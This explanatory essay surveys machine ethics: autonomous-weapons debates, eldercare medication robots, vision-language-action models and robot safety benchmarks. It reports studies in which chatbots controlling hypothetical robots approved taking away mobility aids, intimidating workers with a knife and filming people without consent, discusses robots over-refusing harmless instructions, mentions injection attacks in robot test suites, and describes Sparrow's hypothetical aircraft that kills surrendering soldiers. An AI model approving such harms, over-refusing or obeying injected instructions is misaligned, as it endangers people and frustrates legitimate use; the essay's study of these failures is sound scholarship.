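In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that a robot could behave better than soldiers do, without claiming that it would behave perfectly. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure who is in front of it, even if this gets it destroyed. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It could also avoid the human habit of ignoring evidence that doesn't fit expectations, which may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

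His main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or unnecessarily damaging their property. About 17% thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Some 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Respondents with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated noncombatants.

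These figures are bad, and Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* fairly argues that a robot only has to behave better than the average soldier. But the survey has no data on robots. Arkin's list of the causes of war crimes also includes unclear orders and pressure for a high body count, which come from superiors. A robot that feels no anger would still carry out the attacks of a commander who rated every target's military necessity at 5.

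Emotions can also stop people from killing. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, in which only 15% said they had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians have since questioned these figures. If they are even roughly right, many soldiers are reluctant to kill, and replacing them with robots would remove that restraint as well as the anger.

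A lower rate of crimes might not mean fewer crimes. Suppose soldiers kill someone unlawfully in 10 of every 1,000 firefights and robots do so in 5. If a government that no longer risks its own troops gets into four times as many firefights, the number of unlawful killings rises from 10 to 20.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the Blog of the APA, makes the more modest argument that countries shouldn't ban these weapons yet, because there are strong moral reasons to keep developing them. Further research could show whether Arkin is right, but Wallach warned in 2016 that a ban might then come too late.

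### Telling fighters from civilians

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, objects that armies are about to leave decisions about killing to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". He has argued that the machines' sensors can't reliably pick out civilians, and that the law offers no definition of a civilian that a programmer could use. The 1977 protocol defines civilians as, roughly, everyone who isn't a combatant. He also argues that machines don't understand what people are doing and would miss, for example, that children had been forced to carry empty rifles.

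Deep learning has weakened the first of these points. A neural network can now learn to recognise a rifle, but it would also recognise the child's rifle. Even an accurate classifier can do badly when few of the people present are fighters. Suppose it is right about 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians. In a town with 20 fighters among 1,000 people, it would mark 19 fighters and 49 civilians as targets, so 72% of its targets would be civilians. On a battlefield where 900 of the 1,000 people are fighters, it would mark 855 fighters and 5 civilians. This is a good reason for Arkin to keep his robots out of counter-insurgency.

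Soldiers face the same problem, but they can look again, shout a warning or ask a neighbour who someone is. A robot could do some of this too. Arkin's design lets it move to get a better view when it isn't certain enough to attack.

Sharkey's objection also has little force against a weapon that attacks only other machines. The Phalanx gun on American and British warships has an automatic mode for shooting down incoming missiles, and no civilian looks like one. A longer-range system, however, might mistake an airliner for a military aircraft.

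According to *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser find objections of this type unsatisfying because better technology might remove the problem. This limitation matters more to a philosopher asking whether autonomous weapons are wrong in principle than to a government deciding what to do about the weapons it can buy now.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, looked for a limit that no improvement could remove. In their thought experiment, an engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch. A robot must release her if the code is safe and detain her if some input would make the code send a train into a group of workers. She hands over all the code, so the robot has all the information it needs, but no algorithm can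 give the right answer for every possible program.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's halting problem. If a checker could always correctly predict whether a program will eventually stop, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would then be wrong about that program.

The result is correct but has little practical importance. It doesn't show that people would do better, and Englert and colleagues avoid claiming that they would. An army also doesn't have to judge every possible program, because it can reject any program its engineers can't verify. The result is more useful when applied to the weapon's own software, since no general test could guarantee that an arbitrary program will obey the laws of war in every situation.

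### Who would be responsible?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misunderstood the situation, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow considers who could be held responsible in the pilot's place.

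Sparrow starts with the programmers. They would be to blame if they had been negligent, but they may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets. And a weapon that learns from experience may do things that they could neither predict nor control. He thinks that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The officer who sent the aircraft is the more natural candidate for blame, since armies already hold officers responsible for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and Sparrow argues that the more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choice.

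The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. Responsibility involves the possibility of punishment, and on Sparrow's account punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer in a way other people could take seriously. Someone could switch the aircraft off or smash it, but a victim's family would have no reason to think it had suffered. If engineers built a machine that could suffer like this, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war.

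Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but understand too little to be responsible for their actions. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for each death, because killing people when no one can treats them like vermin. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

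Several philosophers reply that armies already have ways to share responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command can divide it among the people who contribute to a weapon's behaviour. Another proposal is a "blank check", in which someone of high rank accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Victims' families would then know who had accepted responsibility, though Sparrow could object that volunteering for blame doesn't make a person guilty. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges Sparrow on the remaining possibility, punishing the machine.

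The best reply may be that the officer is at fault for the earlier decision to release the weapon. If she can't predict whom it will attack, she shouldn't release it near people who might surrender. If she does, a court could punish her for recklessness even though she didn't choose the victims. Existing law makes this difficult because most war crimes require intent or something close to it. But a legislature could change the law, and a state can owe compensation even if nobody is guilty of a crime.

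Sparrow's argument also applies to fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were similar enough to other long-range weapons for the usual rules to work. The aircraft in his example has beliefs and values of its own, and nobody has built one like it. But an officer may be unable to predict what a neural network will do even if it has no values, so part of Sparrow's worry already applies.

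### Human judgement and the right reasons

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the laws of war require human judgement, so a machine can't comply with them just by producing the right results. He compared the decision to kill with a trial. Even if a computer always reached the same verdict as a good jury, the defendant would have grounds to complain that nobody had considered his case. On this view, proportionality is a duty to think about whether certain deaths are justified, which a machine doesn't do by looking up a limit in a table.

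One answer is that war has never been much like a trial. An artillery crew that fires at a set of coordinates doesn't consider the case of each person there. Asaro can reply that an officer chose the coordinates and could have refused. But an officer also chooses where to send an autonomous weapon, so the disagreement is over how specific the officer's decision has to be.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, similarly objects that killing by machine fails to show the respect that people owe even to their enemies. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply with the same title in the same journal, answers that widely accepted weapons, such as cruise missiles, show no more respect. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, admit that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter whether a person or a machine does the killing. They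 suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be killed only to other human beings, who accept the same risk in return.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser offer two arguments of their own. The first is that no set of rules can capture moral judgement. This argument is close to Dancy's view and is a problem for Arkin's governor. An objection in The Gradient is that they overlook machine learning, which doesn't need anyone to write the rules.

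Their second argument is meant to apply even to a machine that makes no mistakes. Most people would object to sending a soldier to war who kills only lawful targets but does it because he hates their race, even though he breaks no rule of distinction or proportionality. Many would also object to sending a sociopath who follows the rules without caring about the lives at stake. Purves and colleagues conclude that people who kill should do so for the right reasons, and that a machine can't do this because it can't act for reasons at all.

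*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that soldiers don't reliably act for good reasons either. A machine that can't act for a wrong reason may be preferable to a soldier who probably acts for a right one but might not. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* also rejects the argument, and *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* claims that both this objection and Sparrow's rest on an incoherent assumption.

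The argument has the awkward consequence that a landmine able to recognise children and spare them would face a moral objection that an ordinary mine doesn't. An ordinary mine explodes under anyone who steps on it, but the smart mine would choose whom to kill, and would do so without the right reasons. Purves and colleagues accept this, but think the smart mine might still be better overall, because other considerations, such as a large reduction in civilian deaths, can outweigh the importance of acting for the right reasons. Their objection holds however good the technology becomes, but it doesn't support an absolute ban, so Arkin could accept it and still think that armies should use his robots.

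### Meaningful human control

The idea behind meaningful human control, a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013, is that a weapon doesn't have to make the moral judgement if a person makes it. Advocates differ on the details, but they generally want the person who uses a weapon to understand how it works, know enough about the place where it will be used, be able to intervene, and answer for the result.

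Having a human approve each attack is the most obvious form of control, but Sparrow explains why it may not last. The operator needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam, and air combat may soon move too fast for anyone to react. Once one country lets its weapons fire without approval, others have a strong reason to do the same. Sparrow adds that a pilot who relies on a computer to identify aircraft as friend or foe isn't fully in control, even if he presses the button himself.

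A human in the loop can also approve attacks as a formality, with hardly any judgement. Suppose a system proposes 90 targets in an hour and 10% of them are wrong. An operator who spends 40 seconds on each, with only the system's own pictures, may approve all 90 and so authorise nine wrongful attacks.

Commanders can also control a weapon by limiting its area, time and type of target before launch, so that they can judge the likely harm themselves. If a weapon may attack only warships, within a small area of open sea, for the next 30 minutes, an officer can check that no ferry is due and decide whether the risk is acceptable. She can't do this for a weapon that will search a city for armed men over the next month, because she doesn't know who will be there.

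People can still disagree about where human control ends. In a paper for the UN's disarmament office, Arkin defines lethal autonomy as the ability to attack without a human starting or confirming the attack. He adds that a human is still in the loop at the highest level, because someone has to give the robot its mission. By that standard almost any weapon is under human control, including one that searches a city for a month, so a rule requiring "meaningful" human control would exclude very little unless "meaningful" means more than assigning the mission.

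### Autonomous weapons in late 2026

Autonomous attacks on people are hard to confirm because the same drone can often fly with or without a human choosing its targets. In the best-known case, a UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with Libya's government had used drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, to pursue retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described the Kargu-2 as able to attack without a data link to its operator, but didn't establish that the drone had chosen its own targets in Libya or killed anyone.

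In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can follow a target in the last part of their flight after jamming has cut the radio link. Such a drone isn't an autonomous weapon by the usual definition if an operator picked the target. But jamming creates the pressure toward autonomy that Sparrow described, and going from following a chosen vehicle to choosing one is a fairly short technical step. Sharkey expected autonomous weapons to arrive piecemeal and with little warning. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, cites growing reports that armed forces are testing, integrating and deploying such weapons, though it doesn't name a case.

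The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban the weapons or specify what level of judgment is appropriate.

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed the AI company Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, to allow every lawful military use of them. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons, but he didn't rule them out permanently. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Amodei's objection is contingent in the sense that Purves and colleagues complained about, but it still led to a serious dispute.

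Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for the review conference they hold every five years. Human Rights Watch and its partners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

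The conference agreed to less than this. According to Anews, a group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity, and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

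The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the others. These rules would allow most of what the Phalanx gun does but would prohibit Arkin's robot from clearing a building, however well its governor worked. They also wouldn't require deciding whether a machine can judge proportionality. But the convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block a binding protocol even if the experts recommend one.

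## What moral choices do robots in homes and care face?

When a housebound patient refuses her pills, a robot can accept her answer, remind her again later or call a nurse. The case suited machine ethicists partly because medical ethicists already agreed on how to handle many kinds of refusal. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and his wife Susan Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, wrote the best-known program for making this choice.

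### The Andersons' medicine robot

The Andersons began with a program that advises doctors when a competent adult has refused a treatment. The doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program describes each option with three scores, one for each duty: benefiting the patient, avoiding harm to him and respecting his autonomy. A score of +2 means the option satisfies the duty as fully as possible, −2 means it seriously violates the duty, and 0 means it makes no difference.

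In one of the example cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because he has an irrational fear of medicines. The scores would look roughly like this:

| Option | Benefit | Avoiding harm | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Difference | +4 | +4 | −2 |

Trying again scores only −1 for autonomy because the doctor questions the patient's choice without overriding it. Accepting the refusal scores +1 rather than +2 because a choice made out of irrational fear isn't fully the patient's own. If the patient refused because of a long-held religious belief, accepting would score +2, and the difference between trying again and accepting would be −3. The ethicists say the doctor should try again in the first case and accept the refusal in the second.

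The Andersons used a learning program to find the rule that turns these differences into a decision. They gave the program the right answers to four cases, and it searched for a rule that fitted all of them. By their count there were 18 possible kinds of case, and the rule also gave the right answer in the other 14. Under this rule, the doctor should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do some harm or lose him a great benefit.

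*ETHEL* (Anderson and Anderson, 2008) adapted the idea for the care of elderly people. For each drug, someone enters the time to take it, the greatest harm that missing it could do and the number of hours until that harm occurs, along with similar figures for the lost benefit. The scores for harm and lost benefit then change as time passes. Suppose the harm from missing a heart drug grows by 0.5 an hour and reaches its maximum of 2 after four hours. Suppose also that the rule requires another reminder once the harm reaches 1 and a call to a nurse once it reaches 2, since a call interferes more with the patient's choice. The robot would accept the patient's first refusal, remind her again after two hours and call the nurse after four.

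Missing a painkiller might never reach either threshold. According to AZoRobotics, the Andersons programmed a Nao, a small humanoid robot that can hold a pill bottle, to back off when a patient refuses a drug like this.

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a simulated robot and a real one that compare six actions, including reminding, warning, notifying someone and recharging, on seven duties. When a reminder is due, reminding scores +1 for honouring commitments and every other action scores −1, so the robot gives the reminder. Warning the patient scores −1 for autonomy and notifying someone scores −2.

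Anyone can read the learned rule and dispute it, which is hardly possible with the weights of a neural network. The rule also covers combinations of scores that the Andersons never gave the program. But people supply the information behind the scores. The robot can't tell a religious conviction from a phobia, and a doctor has to say how bad a missed dose would be, so people do much of the judging before the robot acts. The method also depends on cases where ethicists agree, so it has no examples to learn from on questions they dispute.

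The public seems to want robots to defer to patients. In experiments that Michael Laakasuo and colleagues published in 2022, about 2,150 people read about a doctor who ordered a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Participants were less willing to accept forced medication by a robot nurse than by a human one, and they preferred nurses of either kind who respected the patient's refusal.

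### What the robot decides and what its buyer decides

Care robots could face many other choices. *Identification and discussion of relevant ethical norms*, from the European research project ACCOMPANY, describes household robots that could fetch things, learn an elderly person's routine and call for help after a fall. In Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, a robot has to tell an intruder from a neighbour who heard a fall and wants to come in. Ramanayake (2022) proposed testing elder-care robots on a set of ethically difficult scenarios.

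Many care ethicists worried more about how robots would affect care as a whole. Noel Sharkey, the critic of autonomous weapons, and Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist, set out the main dangers in their 2012 paper *Granny and the robots*. Old people might have less human contact, feel that machines handle them like objects, and lose their privacy and freedom. Robots might also deceive them or treat them like children.

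The Sharkeys imagined a robot that sees someone about to climb on a chair to reach a cupboard. It could warn her or physically stop her, and the Sharkeys feared a gradual slide towards robots that give orders. They also saw benefits, because a robot that helps an old woman wash or fetch things could make her less dependent on other people. There is a similar trade-off between safety and privacy. People often fall in bathrooms, so a robot meant to call for help has to monitor them where they least want a camera.

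Deception can happen even if nobody intends it. Vallor and Bekey point out that people form strong attachments to machines that simulate emotions only superficially, and that even experts who know how the machines work can do so. They imagine a chatbot that befriends lonely old people and then starts telling them which political candidate it "fears" or "loves". A person can arguably enjoy a robot's company without being fooled, much as people enjoy novels, but this argument is less convincing for someone with dementia.

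Aimee van Wynsberghe, an ethicist who studies the design of care robots, looks at one task at a time. When a nurse lifts a patient out of bed, she also makes eye contact, notices whether he is in pain and gains his trust. A robot that lifts patients by itself removes this contact, while a powered suit worn by the nurse keeps it and protects her back. Vallor argued in 2011 that carers develop virtues such as empathy by looking after others, and that they may lose this chance if they hand the work over to robots. She accepted that robots could also give exhausted carers the support they need to go on caring.

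People make most of the moral choices about robots in homes and care. A robot may decide whether to remind a patient again, but people decide whether it has a camera, whether its face smiles and how many nurses work alongside it. Suppose that robots carrying laundry and meals save each of five carers 96 minutes of an eight-hour shift. That adds up to eight hours, so the manager can let the carers spend the time with residents or cut one of the five jobs. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) includes a scene set in a care home in 2036, where staff use the time to help residents enjoy meals and to chat with them. This would be a good outcome, but it depends on the manager and the budget rather than on the robot's moral judgement.

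Physically restraining somebody involves choices by both people and the robot. Designers decide whether to make the robot strong enough to hold a person back, and owners decide whether to switch this function on. If it is on, the robot has to judge whether, for example, a woman standing on a chair is in enough danger to justify restraining her. If the designers leave the function out, the robot doesn't have to make that judgement, but the woman might fall.

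### How an instruction becomes a movement

The Andersons' robot chose from a short list of actions that people had defined. Many of today's most advanced robots use a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes in images and instructions and outputs movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a humanoid told to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and puts it in the bin.

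Google DeepMind divides the work between two models. A reasoning model talks to the user, views the scene through cameras and breaks a long task into steps. The vision-language-action model turns each step into motor commands. The American company Figure makes a similar division within a single model. In its *Helix*, a slow part sets the goal and a fast part updates the robot's movements 200 times a second. In *Introducing Helix 02*, the fast part receives images from cameras in the head and palms, readings from touch sensors in the fingertips, and the positions of the joints. It controls every joint from the legs to the fingers.

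Engineers train such models largely by imitation. They collect recordings in which a person guides a robot through a task, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded movements from the images and the instruction. One network can learn hundreds of tasks this way, whereas Levine and colleagues had to write a measure of success for each task. But the recordings don't include people's reasons for what they do, such as why someone checked that a pan was cold before putting it on a low shelf.

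The same instruction can be harmless in one room and dangerous in another. "Put the pan on the low shelf" is fine in an empty kitchen, but if the pan is hot and a toddler is sitting by the shelf, following the instruction could burn the child. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call this problem semantic safety. It covers common-sense limits that nobody could list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. In one of their examples, picking up a chainsaw to cut through a table leg is right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing the table. A filter that checked only for dangerous words would stop both robots but allow the instruction about the hot pan.

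A model trained only on movements may lack facts that a model trained on huge amounts of text has probably learned, such as that peanuts can kill some people. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure trained its newest model, Helix 2.5, from scratch on its own data about human behaviour, whereas Helix 02 started from a model already trained on images and language. If Helix 2.5 lacks such facts, another part of the robot has to supply them.

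### Do robots refuse harmful instructions?

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a test called ASIMOV to measure how well AI models recognise dangerous instructions. They started with injury reports from American hospitals and photographs of ordinary rooms. AI models then turned the reports into written scenes and added hazards to the photographs, such as a small child next to the robot. They generated several instructions for each scene, and people judged more than 1,000 instructions as desirable or undesirable. An AI model's score is the share of instructions on which it agrees with the people.

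They also tried giving the models a constitution, a list of rules in plain English, before each question. One of the lists was Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. When somebody asked roboticists in 2009 about building in those laws, the answer was "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A language model can now take the English text as input, though it may still apply it badly. Taken strictly, the law against injuring a human being would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery.

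Sermanet and colleagues therefore had a language model invent situations in which a rule gives the wrong result, amend the rule and repeat. For one model-written constitution, this raised agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%. Agreement reached 84.3% with the best constitution, higher than with human-written rules or no rules, but this still left disagreement on about one instruction in six. The researchers suggest putting the constitution in a separate "safety brain" that could block the robot's main model, but they didn't build one.

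In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave the leading models of September 2025 a second version of the test, which went beyond yes-or-no choices. On written scenes, the top three models named the likely injury correctly 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at judging how an action would change the danger, where the best score was 74%. Scores also fell on short videos, by 40 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 27 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

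The models also struggled to pick the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented an injury. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average. A robot arm moving at half a metre per second travels about 37 centimetres in that time, which is far enough to miss a falling child.

In another part of the test, models were given a limit on the robot's body, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm, and had to point to the objects in a picture that were safe for the robot to lift. They pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. This mostly tests physical understanding, but a care robot needs such understanding to make a sensible moral choice about lifting a patient. More reasoning time helped all the models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) reports significant gains in safety for the company's newer reasoning model.

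In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues tested how robots controlled by chatbots might treat different people. They told several chatbots to imagine controlling a robot, described the people around it by characteristics such as nationality, religion or disability, and asked how the robot should behave. They also asked whether harmful tasks were acceptable. The models overwhelmingly approved taking away a person's mobility aid. Several accepted using a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers or taking photographs in a shower without consent. One suggested that the robot show disgust towards people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish.

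The chatbots were older than today's models, and no robot moved. But the mobility aid example shows why it is hard to tell when a robot should refuse. Putting a walking frame in a cupboard is helpful if its owner has gone to bed and asked for more space, but it could trap her if she is sitting in a chair. The robot needs information about where she is and what she wants, as well as which objects are in the room.

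A robot can also fail by refusing too often. If one instruction in 1,000 is harmful and the robot judges 95% of both harmful and harmless instructions correctly, it will refuse about 50 harmless instructions for each harmful one. Its owner may well switch the safeguard off as a result.

Newer tests therefore give the robot more options. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada describes, measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called RoboRisk, with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot. The robot should refuse some tasks, and in others it has to repair a dangerous plan or respond to a hazard that appears halfway through. Another group contains injection attacks, in which someone puts malicious instructions into the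 material the robot processes.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) compares many of these tests and finds none that scores how well real robots carry out what real users want over repeated sessions. One such case would be a patient who refuses pills every morning for a month. *ARC* (2026) adds that ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A factory might make its robots stop whenever a person comes near, but a robot that did this in a care home couldn't help anyone out of bed.

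### Home robots in late 2026

Figure reported a home trial on 17 September 2026. Adcock (2026), the company's founder, wrote that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots, without any new training, to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. Figure had trained the robots for these tasks elsewhere, with different objects.

Infobae reports that Figure gave no credit for partly finished tasks in its tests and counted any safety intervention by a person as a failure. To tidy a living room, for example, a robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each. In Kommersant's *Figure's approach is built on pretraining*, Levi reports 237 successes in 420 attempts, or 56%. A version without the general training on human behaviour succeeded in about 9% of attempts.

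An all-or-nothing score understates how well the robot handles each toy. If a robot tidied a whole room of 14 equally difficult toys 56% of the time, it would succeed with about 96% of individual toys. If it succeeded with 99% of them, it would tidy the whole room 87% of the time.

These are the company's own figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not been independently peer reviewed. The success rate also doesn't show how many of the 183 failures were dangerous rather than minor, such as badly folded towels. More importantly, the three chores required no interaction with residents, so nobody could refuse the robot's help or give it a conflicting order. The trial is good evidence that robots are getting better at working in unfamiliar homes, but it doesn't show much about whether they can deal with residents.

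Reliability is the main obstacle to selling such robots. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day, 99% of them as intended, would make 100 mistakes a day. Hindustan Times likewise says that a robot that does a task once is much easier to build than one that does it hundreds of times a day for years. It adds that a robot strong enough for heavy work is probably a danger to people nearby. BMW used a Figure robot in a car factory for ten months in 2025, but put up extra safety barriers.

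Humanoid robots are nevertheless selling quickly. Rachman and colleagues give figures of about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and about 82,000 projected for 2026. Few of these robots are likely to be caring for people. Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research.

The company 1X is taking orders for a home humanoid called NEO, at $20,000 or $499 a month. According to Market Business News, 1X planned to start American deliveries in 2026 and says NEO will arrive with only basic autonomy. Owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks. The expert can make the difficult decisions, but is a stranger who may see inside the owner's bedroom. The less the robot can do alone, the more privacy the owner may have to give up. Visitors, like pedestrians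 near driverless cars being tested, haven't agreed to take part.

There is some evidence that simpler care robots help. Market Business News describes a 2025 review of 41 studies, which reported benefits for depression and quality of life along with concerns about usability and safety. The studies covered several types of robot and don't show that the new humanoids can safely provide personal care. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, said recently that robots were 5 to 10 years away from being part of daily life. Google DeepMind currently forbids customers to use its reasoning model wherever a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, or for healthcare, so a hospital couldn't use it to bring patients their pills.

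## Which capabilities does sophisticated ethical decision-making require?

If a patient tells the robot that brings her pills "I can't take this any more", she may mean the tablet, its side effects or her life, and each calls for a different response. Four accounts describe what a machine would need to handle moments like this. They address different questions, which explains many of the differences between their lists.

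### Four accounts of what a machine would need

Moral philosophers usually write about principles and reasoning because they can assume that people already have feelings, bodies and some idea of what others are thinking. Wallach and Allen started from these assumed abilities. Wallach points out that robots will have them only if somebody builds them in. His list of faculties beyond reason includes emotion, empathy, social skill, a body among other bodies, an understanding of what words mean, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and intend).

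Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011) limit this claim in *Consciousness and Ethics*. A machine in a narrow setting may need few or none of these faculties, and it doesn't always have to copy the human version. For example, a cabinet that unlocks a pill drawer at eight each morning needs no empathy, but a robot that talks to the patient while she takes the pills probably needs something that does the same job as several of the faculties, even if it works quite differently.

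Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts, asked what ordinary people expect of one another. Their answer, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), is a moral competence with five elements:

- a system of norms
- a moral vocabulary, with words for norms, for violations and for responses such as blaming or forgiving
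- moral judgement, which includes detecting a violation and working out who is to blame
- moral decision and action
- moral communication, such as explaining, criticising and apologising

*Learning How to Behave* describes norms and vocabulary as the constituents of moral competence and the other three elements as activities. A robot can have some of these elements without the others. Young children often notice that someone has broken a rule but have trouble following rules themselves. Similarly, a robot might be good at spotting mistreatment on a hospital ward but unfit to look after patients.

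Malle and Scheutz's account is largely about what would convince people that a robot has moral competence, and they don't claim to define "true" moral competence. People can be too easily convinced. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, mentions an experiment in which people trusted a robot in an emergency despite evidence that it was malfunctioning and giving bad advice.

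Kuipers asked how a robot could deserve trust. In *Why and How Should Robots Behave Ethically?* he uses a simple game to show why trust matters. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice gives Bob her money, he can turn the $15 into $40, then either split it with her or keep it all. If Bob cares only about his own money, he will keep the $40. Alice can foresee this, so she keeps her $10, and they end up with $10 and $5 instead of $20 each. Kuipers thinks moral norms help people avoid this outcome, and that robots built to maximise their own reward would lead people back to it.

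*How Can We Trust a Robot?* argues that moral decisions are often urgent, that situations vary too much for short rules to separate right from wrong, and that a robot therefore has to learn. The proposed design reacts quickly by matching the present situation to stored rules and cases, reviews the result when there is time, and learns more slowly from many such reviews. A case has the form ⟨S, A, S′, v⟩, where S is the situation, A the action, S′ the situation that followed and v a verdict of good or bad. For example, if a robot wakes a sleeping patient to give her a pill and she gets up confused and falls, the robot stores this as a bad case and looks for a different action the next time she is asleep. If the robot drops most of the details, the case becomes a rule against waking patients.

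The difficulty is deciding which cases are similar. A sleeping patient and an unconscious one may look much the same on camera, and a robot that matched them by posture would leave the unconscious patient alone. The measure of similarity therefore already has to contain a lot of the moral knowledge. Kuipers lists learning such measures among the open problems.

Vallor's account starts from Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to work out what a particular situation calls for. In her essay for Wallach and colleagues, she describes three ways a program built on strict rules can go wrong. It may apply a rule too rigidly, for instance by telling a murderer the truth about where his victim is hiding. It may freeze when two rules conflict, or settle the conflict arbitrarily. She suggests that a machine could instead begin with simple rules and the example of good people, and gradually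 get better at perceiving and reasoning about moral situations. She calls this prospect purely hypothetical. Wallach and Vallor (2020) nevertheless argue that human-level AI can be reliably safe only if it has something like virtue.

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons say they think machine learning cannot achieve practical wisdom. At best, they argue, it could produce the morality of a nice teenager, who means well and copes with routine situations but doesn't know when to break a rule. In one of their examples, a man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day and then gets the chance to hear a band he has always wanted to hear. A teenager might insist that he keep his promise, but some adults would forgive him for going.

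Engineers could train a system on examples of keeping promises and on examples of living well, but it would still need a way to rank the two. Groff and Symons doubt that a third set of examples would help, because the system might then need a way to rank what it learned from that set too. This argument seems to apply equally to people, who also learn to weigh promises against other things from a limited number of experiences. Groff and Symons hold that wisdom, by definition, isn't a generalisation from past cases. That makes their conclusion depend heavily on Aristotle being right, as they acknowledge, and it does little to help predict which mistakes a well-trained machine would make.

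### Where the accounts agree

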